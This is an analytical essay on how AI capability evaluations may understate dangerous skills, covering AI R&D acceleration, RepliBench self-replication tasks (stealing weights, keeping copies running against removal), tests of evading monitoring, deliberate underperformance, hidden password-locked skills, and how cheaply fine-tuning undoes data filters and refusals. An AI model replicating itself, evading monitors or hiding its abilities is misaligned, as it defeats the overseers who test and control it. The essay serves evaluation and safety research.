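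The experiment also lets us compare automatic and human grading of the same work. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A developer who relied on that tool would have thought the research much better than the human experts did. The agents' own AI reviewer was stricter and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults the experts later found, but listed them among so many minor complaints that the agents treated all the complaints as similarly important.

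If a strict AI reviewer can recognise good research, developers could use it to reward models during training, which would make open-ended research much easier to target. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer has this ability, because both papers it reviewed deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the result. They had not yet tested Opus 5 or later models.

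Newer evidence points the same way. METR's update to its capability tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

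None of this shows that coding scores are inflated, since designing a useful evaluation is a different task from fixing a program. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting data to make a result look better. The agents instead gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But a time horizon of many hours does not mean that an agent can do any research project that takes a person many hours.

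It isn't clear how much this missing judgment limits the danger. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, as opposed to steadily improving a number that a program can check. If it depends mostly on the latter, agents with poor judgment could still speed up development considerably while people choose the goals.

### Success on researchers' real work

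OpenAI has measured how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Success rates rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. METR's tests allow no such help, so the two success rates measure different things.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on that chart predict. He blames benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail, and says METR recognises the problem.

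He is probably right that tidy tasks make the models look more capable than they are, but the slow growth is harder to interpret. Researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, and OpenAI reports that its own staff do this. If October's four-hour tasks were messier than June's, the success rate could stay flat while the agents got better. A researcher may also step in to save time on a task that the agent would eventually have finished. The data are better evidence that agents still need supervision than that their progress has slowed.

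### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside AI companies. The evidence these companies have offered so far is mostly their own account of their work.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The company also says Claude writes 80% of its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck, so the share of code is a poor measure of how much faster the whole company moves.

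Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In a private version, the company was less certain. It put its central estimate of the overall speed-up just below two and judged that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible.

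METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the closest thing to an outside check on any of these figures. METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

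The assessment is only partly independent evidence. Anthropic supplied the data and removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main points.

Test inflation may also affect METR's estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Developers optimize for such tasks. If Anthropic had become better at raising benchmark scores over the past year, part of the 1.9 would be inflation rather than faster progress. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison.

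When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One explanation METR considers is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Another is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement.

Reports from staff are even less reliable as a measure of progress. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence. Its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if the estimates were accurate, a person who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish and for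 colleagues to review the results.

Anthropic's published report may nevertheless have understated the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Better tests would not fix this kind of understatement, because it comes from how a company summarises uncertain evidence.

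Unreleased models can cause surprises too. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and METR says its own figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Someone who saw only the public models would have underestimated the pace even if every published score was accurate.

### Self-replication as the untargeted case

Self-replication fits the asymmetry argument's premise better, because there is no obvious market for a model that copies itself to other machines and resists removal, and no developer says it trains for this. If the ability improves anyway, the natural explanation is spillover from training for other skills.

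The UK AI Security Institute tests for self-replication with RepliBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families. The benchmark divides self-replication into obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, getting a copy running on new computers and keeping it running there. In one task, a model has to buy computing power from a simulated cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that a bank or similar service would make.

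The first five models *RepliBench* tested could rent cloud computers, steal weights protected by simple security, and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat but were improving rapidly.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Over much of the same period, the best success rate on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but we would expect a similar rise if self-replication draws mainly on ordinary software skills. Some of its steps, such as renting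 a server and installing a program on it, are routine jobs for a coding agent.

By late 2025, models in these tests did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. Commercial developers have little reason to train a model to stay on a machine whose owner wants it gone, which may be why models lag there, but the task may also just be harder.

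High scores on RepliBench don't show that a model could replicate in the real world. The tasks are simplified, many of the outside services are simulated, and in a real attempt the model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. As with multi-step exploits, a model that usually manages each step could still fail most complete attempts. UK AISI designed the benchmark mainly to rule out the danger, because a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate.

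A low success rate might still be enough for a model to keep spreading, however, because it can try many targets. If each copy attacked a thousand devices and succeeded on 0.2% of them, it would produce two new copies, and the number would keep growing unless defenders removed copies faster. A test that reports the share of successful attempts doesn't show whether a model could sustain that growth. The institute also says it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best, and its figures stop in 2025, so today's best models would probably score higher.

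In newer experiments published in October 2026, Anthropic studied whether small models could spread between poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security obstacles. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that a model with 9 billion parameters managed to run on eight of nine types of hardware. Anthropic said no fully autonomous replicator existed.

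Anthropic also predicted that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The prediction extrapolates from tests that left out some of the hard parts, so the date deserves little confidence. But if the improvement comes from general skill at software and long tasks, as the institute's results suggest, developers can't stop it just by leaving self-replication out of their training.

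## How much capability do refusals and weak testing hide?

A model that breaks into a test system without cheating must have the skill to do so, but a model that fails may have the skill too, if the testers didn't manage to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* therefore argues that tests can establish the least a model can do, but not the most. This is the best reason to expect tests to understate dangerous abilities, and it holds whatever developers train their models to do.

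The asymmetry argument works only if tests understate dangerous skills more than useful ones. Refusals and filters plausibly have that effect, because developers aim them at harmful requests. But small computing budgets, poor tools and short test periods can lower scores in any subject, including coding. A model could also underperform on purpose, though Anthropic found no sign of this when it monitored Mythos 5.

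### Refusals

Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only model. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The released model refused these tasks, so testing it alone would not have shown whether it could do them. The helpful-only version still fell well short of what such a campaign requires, so the refusals were not hiding that ability.

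By default, though, the results in Opus 5's system card come from the finished model with its safeguards in place. Anthropic switched off the filters for the hacking tests, but even there it doesn't say that it used the helpful-only version.

Even a helpful-only model can perform below its full ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that such a model may keep an unintended aversion to harmful tasks. A developer can probably remove most of this aversion by including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training. The model may also imitate people instead of trying to solve the task as well as it can. For example, if testers ask it to fool a program that detects harmful behaviour, it may write what a person would write, without working out how to beat the program.

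### Filters around the model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has the extra filters. In its hacking filter, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results. If it is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, 407 of 410 attempts triggered the model's filters, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic therefore treats Fable 5 as about equal to Opus 4.8 at hacking and publishes no separate hacking scores for it. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of the 16 flags, while Mythos 5, the underlying model, averaged 10.75, so on this test the filters hide about half of what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's API doesn't switch to Opus 4.8 by default when the filters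 are triggered, so someone testing Fable 5 that way could record an even lower score.

Whether this is an error depends on what the tester wants to know. The filtered score is the right one for judging what an ordinary user can do with Fable 5. The unfiltered score matters if someone steals the weights or bypasses the filters, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible.

Outside testers may not know that a filter has blocked a reply. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological questions and found that providers' systems silently dropped up to 78.6% of replies. Counting the missing replies as wrong answers would underestimate the model's knowledge, and counting them as refusals would overestimate its safety training. Jin and colleagues recorded them separately.

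Testers can fully remove this shortfall by switching the filters off, as Anthropic did for its published hacking tests and three developers did for the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, but they need the developer's cooperation. Filters do lower measured performance mainly on dangerous skills, as the asymmetry argument requires, but they affect people who test the public product much more than they affect the developer.

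### Small computing budgets

To keep costs down, testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, turns or hours, but the model may have been close to succeeding. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which the institute and Irregular raised these limits on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Their software condensed the record of earlier work so that the models could keep going.

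Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less because they tended to lose track of what they were doing or fail to recover from mistakes.

On AISI's tasks, the success rate rises by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one would add a little over 5 percentage points. Going from 30% to about 35% would take another 50 million tokens.

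An attacker could easily afford these budgets. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. An attacker may also need only one success, while an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several attempts at each.

Larger token budgets also make hacking skill appear to improve faster. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons for an 80% success rate. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

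The 14-hour estimate deserves some caution because the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a 2-hour horizon for the best models, unless the 2-hour figure comes from a fitted trend or from weaker models. A larger token budget can't raise these two models' scores much on the longest tasks, because they already solve nearly all of them.

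A fixed token limit can hide capability on long tasks, because it cuts those off first. UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person needs, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore requires between five and ten times as many tokens. No model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI expects scores on its simulated networks would keep rising if it allowed more than the current 100 million tokens.

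Extra tokens don't help every model, however. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that often ran out of tokens on Cybench, the set of competition hacking problems. Simulating much larger budgets barely raised its success rate, so the model was probably spending its tokens without getting closer to a solution.

Spending may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models solved more Cybench problems with more money, though the gains were uneven, while higher spending did not meaningfully improve results on a test of investigating security incidents. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns and eventual plateaus for models from every period it examines. A low score on a small budget is therefore ambiguous until testers try a larger one.

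### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

Prompting a model to keep trying is one of the simplest ways to uncover hidden capability, but on ExploitBench it raised Opus 5's average only from 9.62 flags to 10.14. The filters on Fable 5 lowered its score on the same test by about five flags, roughly ten times as much as the prompt added for Opus 5.

Anthropic used the benchmark's standard software and built nothing to raise the score, so the prompt's small effect doesn't show how well the model could have done with better tools. Anthropic did raise the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that the model wouldn't run out of time before using its turns if it reasoned slowly.

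In 2024, Project Naptime's tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on memory bugs from 5% to 71%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggests, very tentatively, that later models may need less help from such tools because developers train them to use tools. The modest effect of the prompt to keep trying fits that prediction, but a prompt is a much weaker intervention than a new set of tools.

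AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist meant to make elicitation more systematic. Researchers using it establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and try the prompting methods most likely to help. They can also give the model a command line or internet access, choose the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise one another. They record failed experiments as well as successful ones, so colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI cites earlier research that found such methods could improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

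Researchers usually can't tell how much a method has missed, because they don't know the model's true ability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoided this problem by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover the skill with other prompts, activation steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs), and fine-tuning. Models with a lock based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind a skill, were harder to unlock than those with an ordinary password lock.

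Prompting recovered the hidden skills of both types of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods also seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

This is good evidence that testers who rely on prompts can miss a skill the model already has. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately made the skills hard to find. The difference between the two formats also matters for dangerous-capability tests, since a multiple-choice biology test may reveal knowledge that a model wouldn't show in a longer task.

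A drawback of fine-tuning is that it can teach a skill as well as reveal one. In *The Elicitation Game*, the researchers knew the model already had the skill, so its return showed that they had recovered it. For an ordinary model, a higher score after fine-tuning on hacking exercises may partly reflect new learning, in which case it measures reachable capability. Redwood Research notes that developers can reduce this problem by training on different tasks from those in the test. But the more the tasks differ, the more likely it is that a model that has been holding back will still do so on the test.

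Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could evade monitoring. With standard elicitation, the model did worse than the older Mythos Preview. When Anthropic optimized the prompts automatically or fine-tuned the model on successful attempts, Mythos 5 nearly matched the score Mythos Preview had achieved without either method. Standard elicitation had therefore understated a dangerous skill, although some of the improvement from fine-tuning could be new learning.

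### Better methods found after the test

A score can also become out of date even if the model doesn't change, because users keep looking for better prompts and tools after testing ends. Falling prices have a similar effect by letting more people afford the budgets at which a model succeeds.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a model that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request was in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release. Putting a request in Morse code adds no information about bombs, so the model must already have had the knowledge when the developer tested it. The GPT-4 Turbo result is similar, since the new tools revealed hacking ability in a model that others had already tested.

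Short test periods make such surprises more likely. METR tested Mythos 5 on AI research before its release and judged that the model probably couldn't automate projects lasting several weeks. But METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability because it lacked enough hard, ready-to-use tasks. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

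The obvious remedy is to retest models as methods improve. Redwood Research recommends this if the weights remain secure on the developer's servers. The developer can then add safeguards if the new results are worrying. If the weights are public, people can still learn of a danger from a better test, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model. AISI and Irregular did a form of retesting when they included older models in their larger-budget tests, but retesting after release seems to be much less common than testing before it.

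### Do dangerous skills get less elicitation than coding?

No published study seems to compare how much time, money and skill testers put into each subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, come closest by comparing computing budgets. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five ordinary benchmarks, giving every model the same software and a much larger budget than other testers typically allow. They then compared scores at the largest typical budget with scores at their own limit.

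| Benchmark | Subject | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing and extending software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
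| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The hacking data came from AISI's existing results, in which all ten models were still improving on capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. At first sight, this fits the asymmetry argument, because coding tests already capture nearly all the improvement that a larger token budget can bring, while hacking tests do not.

But the coding benchmarks got much smaller budget increases than FrontierMath. FrontierMath got ten times the usual maximum, while SWE-Bench Pro got less than twice and TerminalBench only 1.4 times. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points on TerminalBench, not far below FrontierMath's gain, but only about 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro. The lack of further gains may therefore be specific to SWE-Bench Pro rather than typical of coding.

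"Still improving" is also an easy standard to meet. McFadyen and colleagues apply the label to any model whose score is rising by at least 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. All six models met this standard on TerminalBench too.

Many people also test coding with smaller token budgets than the largest in common use. Some SWE-Bench Pro testers stop after 50 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate is about 473,000 tokens. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%. A small budget can therefore make a coding score much too low, just as it can a hacking score.

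Coding tests often allow only one answer as well. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit again, the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one correct answer rose by 14.4 points on average. It rose by 12.7 points even when the models weren't given any hint about whether an answer was right. Some of the extra successes may be lucky guesses at what the benchmark's overly strict tests require. But a programmer at work can revise a bad fix, so at least part of the gain probably reflects skill that a single attempt doesn't show.

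The amount of elicitation in hacking tests also depends on when the test was run. AISI originally measured its hacking trend with 2.5 million tokens per task, far less than the 16 million that some testers allow on SWE-Bench Pro. It now uses 50 million on the same hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. The tasks differ in size, so the budgets aren't strictly comparable, but AISI's early tests fit the asymmetry argument much better than its recent ones.

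Better records of test settings would help settle the question. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources of published results on the five ordinary benchmarks gave no token limit. *Frontier Lag* calls weak elicitation typical of academic research on AI capabilities, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to dangerous skills.

### Market pressure and specialist red teams

The best argument that coding gets more effort is that millions of customers have a reason to find out how to get better code from a model, and companies compete to build tools that do it for them. Augment, for example, published a SWE-Bench Pro score for Claude Opus 4.5 running in its own coding agent. Few people can openly do the same for hazardous biology, and filters would block many who tried.

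A small team of specialists may elicit more from a model than many ordinary users would. AISI applies elicitation research to hacking, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, and its testers supplied specialist hacking tools on "The Last Ones". Irregular tests models' hacking skills as a business. Such a team may also have a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it, which an ordinary attacker lacks.

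Redwood Research argues that testers should be compared with the attackers they stand in for. A red team of 100 full-time contractors would have more people, and probably more skill, than all the likely lone terrorists combined. It could use the methods the open-source community publishes, so it would not have to outdo that whole community. By this standard, a test can be adequate for some attackers even if it misses part of what the model can do.

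The argument is less reassuring about states. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that evaluators might not match a government's expertise and resources, and that they lose most of their advantage if the weights leak. It also judged in 2024 that existing evaluations were extremely likely to miss important threats or draw out too little of a model's capability. AISI's larger budgets partly answer that criticism for hacking, but nobody has shown that they match what a state could do.

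Some developers have promised to take attackers' resources into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to elicit dangerous abilities through fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and groups of cooperating agents, scaling its effort to the attackers it has in mind. The review gave this part of the framework 75% and called for details on the resources the company assumed attackers would have and the amount of computing it would spend on fine-tuning, without which the commitment is hard to check.

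On this evidence, hacking doesn't generally get less elicitation than coding. The best-funded hacking tests probably involve more elicitation than an ordinary coding benchmark, while a test of a filtered public model can involve far less. Tests may still underestimate hacking ability by more than coding ability, since long attacks can use enormous budgets, but the cause would be the length of the tasks rather than a lack of effort.

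Much of the work on coding agents should also improve scores on tests of autonomy and AI research, because these tests consist largely of software tasks. Small budgets lower scores on these tests for the same reason they lower scores on long hacking tasks.

Weak testing is more likely to hide capability in biology than in coding. More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, and a model can run a program far more easily than an experiment. Testers have to recruit people, pay for materials and wait weeks to find out how much a model could help in a laboratory. Anthropic tested Opus 5's coding extensively but skipped such trials, releasing the model with no trial of how much it helps a trained biologist.

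## What is lost when developers withhold hazardous data or training?

Refusals and filters around a model hide skills that it already has. A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous skill by removing hazardous text from the pretraining data, leaving hazardous tasks out of reinforcement learning, or weakening that particular skill during training. If this works, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is accurate because the model can't do the task.

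An accurate score can still mislead people about the danger, because the model's reachable capability, what it could do after a modest amount of further training, may be much higher. How much higher depends on what counts as modest. Suppose two models both do no better than chance on questions about dangerous viruses. One answers half the questions correctly after 100 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one update of the model on a small batch of text. The other needs 10,000 steps to do the same. An attacker would have a much easier time with the first model, even though both had the same score before fine-tuning.

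Reachable capability includes skills that fine-tuning teaches a model as well as those it reveals, because an attacker gains just as much from either.

### Removing hazardous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The strict filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining data. In the last stage of training, a milder version also used a small language model to check the flagged documents, and kept those classified as harmless.

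To measure the effect, they used the multiple-choice biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test that Ren and colleagues had compared with general capability. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the public version, so its score was weak evidence of how much biology it knew.

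O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall noticeably.

Anthropic got a weaker result when it tried something similar. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above random guessing and the filtered model lost 2.9 of those points. But the unfiltered model's score was already low, so the experiment doesn't show what the filter would do to a model that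 scored much higher. Surprisingly, the hazard score went up slightly when they added a second check by a stronger model.

Filtering seems to have a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual medical words and phrases left their largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Medical passages often appear in documents about other subjects, and a model can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages.

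However, a low score after filtering can understate what a model is capable of. Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a simple statistical model could use Evo 2's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations and how virulent a virus was, about as well as it could using the activity of a model trained on unfiltered data. The statistical model had some training of its own, so not all of this skill was Evo 2's. But if most of it was, a low score on an ordinary test of Evo 2 would reflect weak elicitation as well as missing knowledge.

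### How much training undoes a filter?

Filtering is much harder to undo than attempts to remove knowledge after pretraining, which attackers can typically reverse within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over about 10,000 steps, and report substantial resistance throughout. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, the method that had made hidden skills hard to recover in *The Elicitation Game*.

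But O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this filter would cost less than $100. They put one run at about ten hours on a single high-end chip, which rents for about $5 an hour. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text.

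Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance. It took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the number used in pretraining, and cost under $80 even for the largest model.

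Fine-tuning on permitted data helped too. When the largest filtered model was fine-tuned to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, it also improved on viral ones, by enough to close 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so it stayed ahead. This result is more worrying for filtering than the one with Wikipedia text, because a company that fine-tunes a filtered model for ordinary biology might unintentionally restore part of the missing skill.

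It isn't clear whether filters will be harder to undo in much larger models. In the protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with model size, but Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed proportionally less fine-tuning. Both studies tested only models with up to a few billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

Developers may be able to raise the cost of restoring what they filtered out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model at intervals during pretraining to get worse at predicting it. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but a twentyfold increase would raise a $50 cost to only $1,000.

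For small models, an attacker's main expense is likely to be obtaining the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which includes questions and a collection of about 24,000 documents, cost more than $200,000 to create, even though the documents are fairly harmless. Collecting truly hazardous material would take rarer expertise. The difficulty of collecting data doesn't protect protein models in the same way, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

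An attacker can also skip fine-tuning and put the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Good elicitation includes tools such as web search, so a filtered model's score without such tools may understate even its available capability.

I think this experiment shows less than it seems to, because the models only had to find answers in an abstract, and the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with it in front of them. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can search for the information doesn't gain much from a model that does the searching. Their argument is convincing when the answer is in one paragraph, but less so when a beginner could find twenty relevant papers and not understand them.

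### Adding the practice that a developer left out

Anthropic says it avoided training Claude Opus 5 on hacking tasks, yet the model became much better at hacking. That doesn't show how much better the same model would be with such training. OpenAI ran an experiment on what hazardous training adds before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model once its weights were public. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

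They first trained the model to stop refusing. Then they used further reinforcement learning to make one version as good as they could at biology and another as good as they could at hacking. The biology version could browse the web, and the hacking version practised on capture-the-flag challenges.

The retrained gpt-oss scored substantially higher on several biology tests than it had before. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the end of refusals and to web browsing, so they were largely drawing out ability the model already had. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3, the company's leading reasoning model at the time, by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level of biological risk. The retrained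 model had also practiced finding errors in laboratory protocols, but it was still worse at this than human experts.

The hacking scores hardly changed. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and still left it below o3. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, or giving up on promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general work with tools, so a little more practice on hacking exercises didn't fix these habits. At least for this model, leaving out hacking practice seems to have kept very little skill untapped.

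Newer models may have more to gain from cyber training. A model that manages long tasks well but has had little practice writing exploits lacks the skill that hacking exercises teach. If cyber training explains Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 at exploitation, similar training might bring Opus 5 to about the same level. The gpt-oss result is also a low estimate of what an attacker could achieve, because Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small sets of exercises, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

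### Half the biology data, the same biology score

OpenAI had also limited what gpt-oss learned in pretraining. It filtered out hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and roughly halved the data from several other biology-related sources. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, which did about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two models scored about the same.

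Filtering may still be useful. A fact that appears in a thousand papers will still appear in about five hundred after a developer discards half at random, which is plenty for a large model to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* tested a much more drastic filter that removed nearly everything on a topic. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also loose, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

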